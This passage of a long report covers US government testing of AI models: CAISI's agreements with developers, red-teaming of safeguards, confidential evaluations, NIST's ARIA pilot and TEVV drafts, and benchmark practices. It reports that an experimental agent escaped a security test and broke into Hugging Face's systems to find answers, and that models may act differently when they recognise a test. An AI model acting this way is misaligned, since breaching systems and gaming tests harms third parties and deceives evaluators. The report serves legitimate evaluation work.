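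Anthropic gave the testers a similar range of models, from completely unprotected to fully protected, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It also shared design documents and the live scores its filters gave each message. One attack worked so well that the company restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. Anthropic and the testers were in touch every day at critical times.

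These are the companies' own accounts, both published on 12 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published two weeks later, mostly refers readers to them, as does the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The agencies would probably not have endorsed the posts if the main facts were wrong. But neither company says how often the same attacks succeeded before and after the changes, so outsiders cannot measure the improvement. OpenAI reports the UK institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

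A search for flaws doesn't measure how secure a product is, because a team that finds nothing may not have tried hard enough. In a presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) describes a way to measure security through such a search. Its software tries many attacks, then keeps and modifies the most promising ones, and NIST compares how much of this effort it takes to break each model. NIST says that ordinary security benchmarks, which use a fixed list of attacks, often make models look more secure than they are.

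### What each side gives

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements, which were with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

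The published accounts show roughly what the two sides exchange, though not every company gives everything in the table.

| | The developer gives | The government gives |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Access before and after release, often with weaker safeguards or none | Test results and reports of weaknesses |
| Permission | A waiver of the terms of service, so that testers may attack the model | Confidential handling of the results |
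| Information | In some cases, design documents, content rules and live scores from filters | Advice on what evidence a safety claim needs |
| Staff | Engineers who build special set-ups and meet the testers | Specialists in AI, hacking and biology, some from other agencies |

Access to a model without safeguards probably improves the validity of tests the most. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about dangerous viruses, and it refuses 40 and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. Its score of 45% reflects both its ability to answer and its refusals. If the same model without safeguards answers 75 correctly, the tester can report 75% as the measure of its ability and study the refusals separately. A criminal who got around the safeguards would be using something closer to the model without them.

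Other agencies add knowledge that NIST lacks. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read o1's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were. This work now goes through TRAINS, a task force that the centre leads. The 2026 agreements also allow tests on classified computer systems, where staff can use questions too sensitive to send to a company.

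The centre makes different agreements with organisations that own tests. NIST's March presentation lists CRADAs and similar contracts with the evaluation group METR, the data company Scale AI, the research institute RAND and several universities, among others. These agreements give the centre access to private benchmarks and let it share versions it has improved.

Neither of NIST's two announcements mentions a right to publish results. In 2024 the institutes published long technical reports on Sonnet and o1, with task-by-task scores on the US hacking challenges. The draft guideline AI 800-2, on automated evaluations, draws on tests of this kind. In 2026 the centre published assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Publishing is easier in such cases because the centre has promised the developer nothing. A company that shares an unreleased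 model has good reason to want the results kept private, since a low score could hurt sales and a high score for hacking could alarm customers.

### Testing without revealing the model or the questions

NIST's older evaluations protected either the companies' software or the test items, but not both. That works badly if a biosecurity laboratory won't show anyone its dangerous test questions and a developer won't give anyone a copy of its model.

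On 27 March 2026 the centre signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit software developer. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says that the partners will study how to run rigorous tests when the model, the data or the benchmark must remain confidential. According to Executive Gov, their main tool is PySyft, which lets a researcher analyse data without seeing or copying it.

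In such a test, the laboratory and the developer might first agree on the scoring program and on what it may reveal. The program would run in a protected environment, put the laboratory's 500 questions to the model, and release only a score, say 62%, so the developer would not learn the questions and the laboratory would not get a copy of the model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that OpenMined has already done a test of this general type. It also lists the techniques that make this possible, including homomorphic encryption (calculating with data that remain encrypted) and secure multi-party computation (calculating a joint result from several parties' inputs without the parties showing them to one another).

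In the o1 test, the testers discovered the formatting faults because they could read what the model wrote. If they had seen only the final score, they might have concluded that o1 was bad at hacking. A double-blind test needs some way to tell a wrong answer from a broken set-up, such as a count of error messages or a few public practice questions. But each extra detail the program releases reveals a little more about the model or the questions.

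NIST plans to use the research in voluntary standards and in studies of how AI affects productivity. Employers would have to share data about their staff and customers for those studies.

### The White House framework of August 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary programme to test whether advanced models could carry out cyberattacks. Participating developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, according to 财联社's *白宫将于周二会晤AI巨头 讨论前沿模型安全测试框架* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The order directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, none of which is a measurement agency, to build the benchmark.

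Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the US had finished the framework by its deadline. Concern about hacking had grown in July, when OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent had escaped a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while looking for the test's answers.

The White House did not publish the framework. It would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The metrics were also undisclosed, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The benchmarks are classified, as are the thresholds that decide which models need testing. A plan to exempt lower-cost open models emerged after officials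 met technology companies on 4 August, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

There are good reasons to keep the test items secret, since publishing them risks contamination and might teach people how to attack real systems. These reasons apply less to the metric. NIST published the cost formula for its speaker tests while withholding an answer key, and MLCommons published AILuminate's grade limits while keeping thousands of prompts secret. Without the metric, an outside researcher can't tell whether a model that "passed" failed at every attack or succeeded at fewer than some permitted number. The case for secret thresholds is somewhat stronger, since a developer that knew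 the limit could train or present a model to stay just below it.

The exemption also matters for safety, because a company cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. But the government can test such a model after release without anyone's permission.

### Whether companies set the terms

Early critics of the arrangement included Schwartz, who warned in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* that OpenAI's efforts to shape the rules in its own favour could undermine the institute's purpose. A company that can stop cooperating at any time has some power over its testers, even if it never threatens to stop. In 2024 the companies decided which versions of their models to supply, and OpenAI supplied one with known defects. The institutes said that more time would have led to firmer conclusions.

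The usual reply is that there would have been no such tests without the agreements, because no US law required them. The tests also led to changes. Two flaws in a widely used product were fixed within a day, and Anthropic rebuilt part of its defences. Between 2024 and 2025 the companies gave testers more access, including to unprotected models and internal documents that the first memoranda had not publicly promised. A company that only wanted the government's approval would have had little reason to help testers break its product.

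The reply is much more convincing about fixing flaws than about informing the public. Companies benefit from repairs, so they and the testers mostly want the same thing. They gain less from a published score that customers can compare with a competitor's, and detailed public reports on unreleased American models have not kept pace with the more than 40 evaluations. The government is partly responsible for this gap. In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, although it released a draft guideline later that month. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre may therefore be under pressure from politicians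 as well as from companies.

On 29 September 2026, the vice president said the administration still prefers cooperation to regulation, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Six AI companies signed an accord that day, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

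A law could settle what the agreements leave open, such as which models the government tests, for how long, and what it must publish. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems and that Congress should strengthen the centre. This would benefit OpenAI, which wants a single national system instead of separate state rules. Legally requiring companies to hand over models would probably not be enough to reproduce the 2025 work, which also depended on company engineers who built special versions of the models and answered the testers' questions every week.

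## Frameworks for designing a test to fit a system, 2024 to 2026

The government's tests of unreleased models focus on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. They are little help to a railway company that has built a customer chatbot on one of those models and wants to know whether it gives correct advice about refunds. No public benchmark covers the company's refund rules, and the chatbot's accuracy also depends on how real passengers phrase their questions. NIST cannot write a test for every such company. Since 2024 it has also been working on methods that organisations can use to design their own tests.

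### The ARIA pilot

In June 2024 NIST announced Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme for observing what happens when people use an AI application. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the programme for oversight or certification, which may have made companies more willing to take part. The pilot covered only language models. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki said this was because there was an immediate need to understand the many settings in which companies and agencies may use them.

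Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the pilot's report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. As in the old speech tests, the developers kept their software, and the test questions were sent outside NIST. NIST's slides, *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, show that developers only had to provide an interface that could open a session, reply to a piece of text, and close the session.

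NIST (2025) describes three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting personal or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to keep to a user's diet, which stood in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. In Pathfinder, it had to give accurate travel advice, because language models sometimes present false information as fact. Stand-ins let volunteers attack a system without handling anything dangerous, but they weaken the test's validity, because a chatbot that withholds plot details might still disclose a customer's address.

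NIST tested the applications at three levels:

- Model testing used a fixed list of 16 prompts across the three scenarios. One asked how to get from Gaithersburg, where NIST has its headquarters, to Baltimore by public transport, and a later one added a friend in a wheelchair.
- In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.
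- In field testing, people used the application as they normally would, and stopped when they had the information they needed.

NIST counted a rule as broken if the application released forbidden content or withheld permitted content, so an application could not do well by refusing every request.

Seven annotators then read 508 conversations and answered set questions about them, making 1,582 annotations. The human testers also filled in questionnaires. Field testers rated the information on seven-point scales, such as "unhelpful" to "helpful", and red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the attacks took. Even with these simple scenarios, the annotators often found it hard to say whether an application had broken a rule. In one set of annotations, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times, or 15% of the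 total.

### How the CoRIx tree combines the answers

NIST combined all this in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) presents CoRIx as an example of a "measurement tree", which keeps the intermediate numbers as well as an overall score, so a reader can trace a bad result back to the questions that caused it.

In the pilot, NIST converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for higher risk. The calculation then has four steps:

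1. Average all the answers to the same question.
2. Average the questions into one score from the annotators and one from the testers.
3. Average those two scores to get a score for the testing level.
4. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

Field testing uses medians instead of means in the first two steps. Model testing has no human testers to ask, so its score comes from the annotators alone.

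Suppose the railway company tests two versions of its chatbot this way. All the scores in this table are invented.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 1 | 3 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 6 | 4 |
| Red teaming, testers | 4 | 4 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3 | 4 |
| Field testing, testers | 1 | 4 |
| **Overall (highest level)** | **5** | **4** |
| Mean of the three levels | 2.7 | 3.7 |

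Version 1 scores 1 in model testing, (6 + 4)/2 = 5 in red teaming and (3 + 1)/2 = 2 in field testing, so its overall score is 5. Version 2 scores 3, 4 and 4, so its overall score is 4 and it looks less risky. Averaging the three levels would instead have made version 1 look less risky. Taking the highest score makes sense if the company mainly fears people tricking the chatbot into promising refunds. If it cares more about ordinary passengers, it should probably choose version 1. The tree still shows the scores beneath the overall one, so the company can see where they disagree.

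### What the pilot found

NIST published example trees for three of the applications.

| | A: travel planning | B: TV spoilers | C: meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Application C's overall score comes entirely from model testing, and the mean of its three levels is only 4.16. For meal planning, model testing consisted of eight prompts. People who planned meals with the application were fairly satisfied. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high scores came from small samples, and offer three possible explanations: the users may have missed faults that the annotators spotted, the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. The last would be a fault in the test, but it would still worsen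 the application's overall score.

Application B's score depends on NIST's choice to use the median of the question scores from field testing. Testers' answers gave scores of 5.00 on three questions, 1.67 on another and 0 on the last, so the median is 5.00 and the mean is 3.33. If NIST had used the mean here, the field testing score would have been 3.46 and the overall score would have dropped from 4.29 to 3.55. A score of 5.00 corresponds to the middle of the seven-point scale, so the typical tester was lukewarm about application B rather than unhappy with it.

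Greenberg and colleagues list unnatural dialogue, superfluous information and broken rules as problems that recurred across the applications. But all three applications scored 4.69 on superfluous information in red teaming, and 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. Applications built on different models for different tasks are unlikely to be so similarly wordy. Two annotators supplied only 65 judgements in the whole category that includes this question, so the similarity may come from how they made the judgements or how NIST processed them.

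NIST tells readers not to compare the three columns, because each describes a different application and task. The scores do not include measurement uncertainty. NIST also matched the questions to the property it wanted to measure only after testing, an approach that can lead an evaluator to pick, even unintentionally, the questions that give a tidy result. NIST says it can match them at the design stage in future, and it plans to explore weighting the questions and to calculate uncertainty. NIST's *Search Publications by* page lists a follow-up dated 18 September 2026, a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations.

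In the pilot, "validity" meant how well an application's output met the requirements of its intended use, which is not how most people who write about measurement use the word. When a railway company reads "low validity risk" in such a report, the rating describes the chatbot's output and doesn't show whether the test was a good one.

### Zero drafts

NIST also wants a formal standard on testing, but committees produce standards slowly. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project called Zero Drafts, in which it writes a full preliminary text and then hands it to a standards committee. NIST says it is doing this because people who work on AI standards keep saying that they need standards quickly and that the work requires many kinds of expertise usually missing from the committees. Meeting both needs is hard because consulting more people normally takes longer.

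For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, publishes a draft, revises it after more comments, and submits the result as a proposal for a new standard. Commenting is much cheaper for a small company than a committee seat, since the company can send one email and its wording may appear in the text the committee starts from. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, lists other sources of input, including listening sessions arranged by outside organisations and the NIST AI Consortium, which NIST relaunched in May 2026 with six task groups. Unlike written submissions, which become part of the public record, remarks at a listening session may not be written down.

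NIST would first give its draft on testing to INCITS/AI, the American committee, which could propose it to SC 42. After handing over the text, NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor to a national body. Companies could therefore raise rejected suggestions again in the committee, which could also drop suggestions that NIST had accepted.

NIST offered four topics and chose two of them, documentation of models and datasets, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST's *Outline* (2025) for the TEVV draft appeared in July 2025. Much of it is about what the four words mean, because people in the field use them inconsistently. NIST arranges them in a concept map:

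- Evaluation is the broadest term. It means finding out, by a clear and documented method, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria.
- Verification is evaluation against a specification. The supplier of the railway chatbot might check that it covers all 40 ticket types named in the contract.
- Validation is evaluation against the intended use. The railway company might check whether passengers actually get the refunds they are owed.
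- Testing is one method of evaluation among several. It follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, such as scoring the chatbot on 300 set questions. Interviewing passengers would be evaluation but not testing.

The chatbot could pass verification but fail validation, for example if the contract didn't mention season tickets. The supplier can verify the chatbot without the railway company's help, but needs that help to validate it because, as NIST points out, a developer knows the model well but usually not how customers will use it. The customer knows the use but not the model.

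NIST put specific methods in an appendix because they vary widely and some are immature. Each entry would describe a method's inputs, outputs, strengths and weaknesses, and when to use it. The main text would cover how an organisation sets its objectives, chooses methods and records its reasons. It would also include advice on working within limits of money, time, skills and technology, the constraints companies usually raise. NIST was unsure about this arrangement and asked commenters to suggest alternatives. Two companies could both follow such a text without running any of the same tests, as with SC 42's earlier standards.

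The outline describes what organisations lose when they make something easier to measure. The railway company could reduce passenger satisfaction to things a computer can count, such as the share of conversations that end without a complaint. This would be cheap and reliable, but it would miss dissatisfied passengers who close the window without complaining. A survey would capture more of what the company means by satisfaction, but it would cost more and give less consistent results. NIST wants evaluators to explain such choices in their reports and to say what they could not measure.

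Industry groups and companies had until 12 September 2025 to influence the first full draft. The trade association TechNet, the US Chamber of Commerce and Hugging Face were among those that commented on the TEVV work. On 30 July 2026, NIST's project page still listed nothing later than the outline, so readers could not yet tell which suggestions NIST had adopted. The documentation draft was further along, and NIST took comments on it until 16 September 2026.

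The project has therefore not yet shown that it can speed up testing standards. Sixteen months after it began, NIST had not released the TEVV draft to the public or submitted it to a committee. The project may still save time later, because NIST hopes to submit texts that are advanced enough to spare the committee much of the early drafting. Even on ISO's accelerated schedule, a text that started from the beginning of the process in December 2026 would not become a standard until around the end of 2028.

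### The TEVV-Athlon

On 7 August 2026 NIST published a draft with more detail on how to design a test, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. It describes its four-stage method as one that an organisation can adapt to almost any AI system, from statistical models to agents. The resulting assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", has several parts, like a decathlon. Its "events" and "tools" test the system and produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

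Marks (2026) names the four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. The example below of how the railway company could go through them is invented, as are its numbers. NIST's draft has its own example.

**Articulate and organise.** The company writes down what it wants to know: whether passengers get the refunds they are owed, whether the company avoids paying refunds it doesn't owe, and whether fewer people need to telephone.

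**Define and construct.** It turns these aims into blocks, such as correct advice, resistance to trickery and ease of use, and then plans three events. The chatbot will answer 300 past enquiries for which refund staff have written the correct answers, employees will try 60 times to trick it into promising money, and 1,000 passengers will use it in a trial. The tools include a marking guide and a short survey.

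**Apply and measure.** The chatbot gets 94% of the past enquiries right but only 81% of those in the trial. Three of the 60 attempts to trick it succeed.

**Synthesise and interrogate.** The company asks what the results mean. The rough uncertainty formula from the law exam gives ranges of about 91% to 97% for the past enquiries and 79% to 83% for the trial, so the gap is too large to be chance. Staff read the failed conversations and find that many passengers never said what type of ticket they had. The past enquiries came from a web form that required this information. The company changes the chatbot to ask for the ticket type, then repeats the trial.

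If the company had used only the past enquiries, it would have launched a chatbot that gave wrong advice to almost one passenger in five. Marks, who advises companies on risk and compliance, reports that the draft recommends several complementary methods, including real-world tests. The draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being useful once people make it a target. For example, if the railway company paid its supplier a bonus for scoring above 95% on the past enquiries, the supplier could tune the chatbot to that web form without improving it for passengers.

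Marks also warns companies against turning the framework into a checklist. In his experience, an organisation can become very good at showing that it has completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. He suggests asking what the evaluation left out, which in this example is passengers who write in Spanish.

NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026. It asked commenters to leave out proprietary information because it may have to release whatever they send. This protects companies but limits what they can usefully contribute, since a developer's best evidence that a test is too expensive or gives misleading results often comes from internal trials of its own product. NIST's first question to commenters was about the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which the 2025 outline had tried to settle. NIST apparently still considered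 them open a year later.

### Fit and comparability

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the TEVV-Athlon as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. Designing a test to fit each system makes results from different organisations hard to compare. If another railway reports that its chatbot got 90% right in a trial of its own design, nobody can tell whether it is better than the one that got 81%.

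The mathematics of measurement trees makes the problem more precise. Greenberg and colleagues define an order for trees that have the same branches and summarise their data in the same way. Tree M₁ ranks at or below tree M₂ if

Fₖ(M₁) ≤ Fₖ(M₂) for every node k,

where Fₖ is the score at node k. One chatbot therefore counts as less risky than another only if it scores no worse anywhere in the tree. The two invented versions of the railway chatbot have no order under this rule, because version 1 is worse in red teaming and better in field testing. Mathematicians call this a partial order. It avoids the false precision of a league table, but it will often leave a buyer without an answer, and the larger the tree, the more likely it is that two systems each win somewhere.

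If two companies build different trees, even this comparison is impossible for the whole trees, but Greenberg and colleagues mention that it could still work for a part the trees share. For example, all the country's railways could agree on one branch of 300 questions about national refund rules, and each could add branches for its own tickets and passengers. The shared branch would have the usual weaknesses of a benchmark, since suppliers would tune their products to it, but the other branches would provide some check on that.

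Greenberg and colleagues suggest that measurement trees may reduce both contamination and this kind of tuning, partly because the trees can include evidence from real users. That is plausible for field tests, since nobody can train a model on a conversation that has not happened yet, but it does not apply to fixed prompts. NIST published all 16 of the pilot's prompts in its report, so anyone who reuses them should assume that newer models have seen them.

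Cost is a more serious objection to tailored tests. The ARIA pilot needed 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and seven annotators, and its scores still had no uncertainty ranges. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that such work can require a large upfront investment. A company can't recruit 1,000 passengers every time its supplier updates the model behind its chatbot, whereas it can run a public benchmark in an afternoon.

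The conflict between fit and comparability matters less to a buyer large enough to run its own test. A railway company choosing between three suppliers can test all three chatbots on the questions it cares about and compare them directly. Those who have to rely on tests designed by others, such as regulators, researchers and small companies, lose out. A small railway that receives three suppliers' reports, each based on the supplier's own test, is in much the same position as the hospital that received one product's F₁ score and another's F₂. The reporting that NIST proposes in its outline would help, because a buyer could at least see what each supplier had chosen to measure and why. It would help much more if suppliers also had to report results on a few shared questions.

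### Measuring whether a standard does any good

Even a well-designed standard may change nothing if companies ignore it, or if they would have done the same things without it. In 2024 NIST's outside advisory committee recommended a project to measure the value of standards. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) proposes a way to do this. Julia Lane, an economist and emerita professor at New York University, wrote the report under an agreement with NIST, but it does not necessarily reflect the agency's views. She found very little earlier work on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and says nobody has yet applied her approach to a standard.

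The evaluator first writes down a "theory of change", the chain of steps by which the standard is supposed to help. A committee draws on experts' time and existing research to produce a published document. Companies then adopt it, which is meant to advance some larger goal, such as faster innovation or fewer harmful errors. Standards bodies tend to evaluate only the steps up to publication. Lane thinks they should also evaluate adoption, which they could estimate from downloads, citations and surveys, and then progress toward the goals themselves.

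The hard part is estimating what would have happened without the standard. One of Lane's examples is software that combines a patient's health records from several sources. A standard on testing might help hospitals choose software that makes fewer mistakes. But the software may be improving anyway, so a simple comparison of errors before and after would give the standard too much credit. Lane recommends looking at the difference in differences:

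effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before).

As an invented example, suppose hospitals that adopt the standard reduce the number of wrongly combined records from 40 to 25 per 10,000, while other hospitals go from 50 to 42. The estimated effect of the standard is (25 − 40) − (42 − 50) = −7, or 7 errors prevented per 10,000. That is about half of the 15 that a before-and-after comparison of the adopting hospitals would suggest.

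This calculation assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the standard. That may be wrong, because the hospitals that choose to adopt it may be better run or have more money. Lane raises this problem of self-selection and a few others. Companies often use several standards at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one, and there may be too few cases to draw any conclusion. The benefits may also take a long time to appear. In agricultural research, the most common delay before an investment paid off was 11 to 20 years, although Lane thinks the delay may be shorter for AI.

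Her report is less neutral in places than its method requires. She writes that consensus standards developed with the people who will use them "inevitably increase innovation", but whether they do is one of the things the evaluation is supposed to find out. She is more careful elsewhere, noting that governments can use technical standards to keep foreign competitors out of a market. She also recommends that independent outsiders carry out the evaluation, which would guard against a standards body being too optimistic about its own work.

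Lane's approach is still a clear improvement on the 2010 TREC study, which mostly asked researchers how valuable they had found the programme. Randomised trials are expensive, but she points out that evaluators can often use data that organisations already collect, which would make her approach affordable in some cases.

The TEVV standard would be a good candidate because evaluators still have time to collect data before it takes effect, as Lane advises. No full draft had been published by the end of July 2026. If each hospital designed its own test, their error rates would not be comparable, so evaluators would also need at least one common measure of errors, used at every hospital whether or not it adopted the standard.

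## Written practices for benchmarks and uplift studies, 2026

NIST's drafts on TEVV let each organisation choose its own methods. On 30 January 2026 the agency released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, with much more specific advice on one method, the automated benchmark, in which software marks each answer. The draft is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI systems. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, such tests cannot meet every objective but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

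Other governments soon built on the draft. In November 2024 the US centre had founded a network of government testing bodies. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. This network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026 to guide outside evaluators who run tests that somebody else wrote. The guide still linked to the January draft, so NIST had probably not issued a final version by then.

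### One benchmark from start to finish

The draft has three stages: deciding what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Suppose an advice charity wants a language model to help its volunteers prepare tax returns, and hires an evaluator to compare two models, A and B. (The charity and all its figures are invented.)

Under Practice 1.1, the evaluator defines her objective. "Which model is better at tax?" is too vague, because it could mean knowing the rules, doing the arithmetic or explaining the result to a client. The Network advises evaluators to define the concept precisely, state what they have left out and measure its components separately where possible. She chooses to test how well models calculate the tax owed by someone with one job. She also has to decide whether average or worst-case performance matters more, since a model that is usually right could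 still make a mistake that gets a client a large fine. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft calls measuring worst-case behaviour an emerging practice.

Practice 1.2 is to choose a benchmark that meets the objective. The evaluator finds a public set of 500 tax problems, each with one correct amount. She reads a sample to check the subject matter and the answer key. If both models were likely to score 98%, the set would be too easy to distinguish them, a problem evaluators call saturation. She also looks for a human baseline and notes the risk of contamination.

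Another weakness of the set is that each problem gives all the facts in a neat paragraph, whereas real clients turn up with missing receipts. She chose the set partly because a computer can easily mark an amount of money. The Network warns that automating marking can push evaluators towards testing what machines can score instead of what the evaluators want to know.

Under practice 2.1 she designs the protocol, which covers the whole test, from the wording of the prompt to the marking. If she tries several prompts on the same problems she uses for the final score, she will partly be selecting for luck. The Network calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". It suggests splitting the problems into three separate sets: two to five problems for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score.

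Those percentages would hold back only 100 to 150 of the 500 problems. They are only a rule of thumb, so the evaluator keeps 200 for the final score, uses five to explore and tunes on the other 295. By the rough calculation from the law exam, the extra problems narrow the 95% range around a score of 80% from about eight points either way with 100 problems to about five and a half with 200.

Practices 2.2 to 2.4 cover carrying out the plan. She numbers each version of her code and records the model version, the company serving it and every setting. She keeps full logs and starts with a small run. In the failures, she finds that model A often writes "$1,240.00" where the marking program expects "1240", so correct answers count as wrong. She fixes the program and repeats the run.

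The Network lists other faults that an average score can hide. A model may refuse some questions, or a provider may serve a cheaper, less precise copy of it, so evaluators should compare early results with published scores. Models may also find answers online, so evaluators turn off web access. A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Some models mention in their answers that they are being tested, but a model may notice without mentioning it.

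The last three practices concern what evaluators do with the results. For analysis (3.1), the draft identifies two sources of random variation: a model can answer the same question differently each time, and a different set of questions would have given a different score. It warns that changes in prompt format may add variation that the statistics do not capture. For sharing (3.2), it suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

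Practice 3.3 is to qualify the claims. If model A gets 81% of the final problems right, "model A is 81% accurate at tax" would overstate the result. The evaluator could instead write that model A, with a calculator and high reasoning effort, found the right amount in 81% of 200 written problems about people with one job. She would add the uncertainty range and say that she did not test explanations or incomplete records.

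### What the settings do to the score and the bill

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. The Network says that higher effort generally improves performance but costs more, and that the trade-off depends on the subject. The invented results below are for model A on the 200 final problems. The costs cover only output, assuming the developer charges $10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words).

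| Settings | Right answers | Tokens per problem | One attempt each | Five attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort, no tools | 62% | 1,000 | $2 | $10 |
| High effort, no tools | 74% | 15,000 | $30 | $150 |
| Low effort, calculator | 73% | 2,000 | $4 | $20 |
| High effort, calculator | 81% | 18,000 | $36 | $180 |

Here a calculator improves the score almost as much as high effort does, for much less money. The charity would not learn this from a report that gave only the 81%, and reporting only the 62% would make the model look much worse at tax than it is with a calculator.

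When a model attempts each problem several times, its score depends on how the evaluator combines the attempts. Suppose that, at the most expensive settings, model A always solves 140 of the 200 problems, solves another 44 half the time and never solves the last 16. Its average score is (140 + 22)/200, or 81%. If a problem counts as solved when at least one of five attempts succeeds, the expected score is 91%. If all five must succeed, it is 71%. For a charity whose volunteers will ask once and use the answer, the average is the most relevant score.

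Testing a model five times on each of 200 tax problems costs the same as testing it once on each of 1,000. The repeated trials show how much the model's answers vary, but they show less about its knowledge of tax because they cover fewer problems. The Network advises evaluators to run several trials per item and to balance the number of trials against their budget.

Grading can cost more than running the model. If the charity also wanted the explanations graded, the evaluator could use another language model, but the Network says she should check its grades against those of human graders on a representative sample. An accountant who spends six minutes on each of 100 explanations would take ten hours, which at $60 an hour costs $600, more than three times the highest computing bill in the table.

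### Four principles that pull apart

The draft gives four principles for designing a protocol: comparability, external validity (how well the test reflects real use), cost control and performance optimisation. An evaluator will often have to sacrifice one for another.

Suppose the evaluator gives both models the prompt she developed for model A, and A beats B by 81% to 76%. She then tunes a prompt for B, and B gets 83%. The first comparison holds the prompt constant, while the second comes closer to showing what each model can do. The Network says evaluators should always mark outputs in the same way, but how strictly they standardise prompts should depend on what they want to learn. If the charity will write a prompt to suit whichever model it picks, the tuned comparison is more useful.

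However, trying 20 prompts on the 295 tuning problems, at high effort and with a calculator, would cost about $1,060 for each model, roughly six times as much as the final test with five attempts. Both comparisons may also differ from real use. A volunteer with a client waiting might choose low effort for a quicker answer, in which case the 73% in the table is a better guide than the 81%.

Running two models at the same reasoning setting doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because their developers may mean different amounts of reasoning by "high". The evaluator could give both models the same budget instead, but this would favour the cheaper one.

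Developers have an interest in how evaluators resolve these conflicts. A company can make its own model look better by tuning its prompt carefully and running a competitor's model with default settings. An outside tester with little time can understate a model's abilities, as the US and UK institutes suspected they had with o1 in 2024. The fairest solution is probably to report two scores for each model, one with shared settings and one with tuned settings, and to state how much effort went into the tuning. That roughly doubles the cost of the final test, so a tester who can afford only one score should at least say which settings it used.

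### The Princeton case for measuring reliability

The researchers at Princeton University who commented on the draft thought that it concentrated too much on capability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, using twelve metrics based on engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. By reliability they mean a property of the AI system, not the consistency of a test's results. They divide it into four parts:

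- Consistency: whether the system behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it copes with a reworded request, rearranged data or a failed connection.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence is a good guide to when it will fail.
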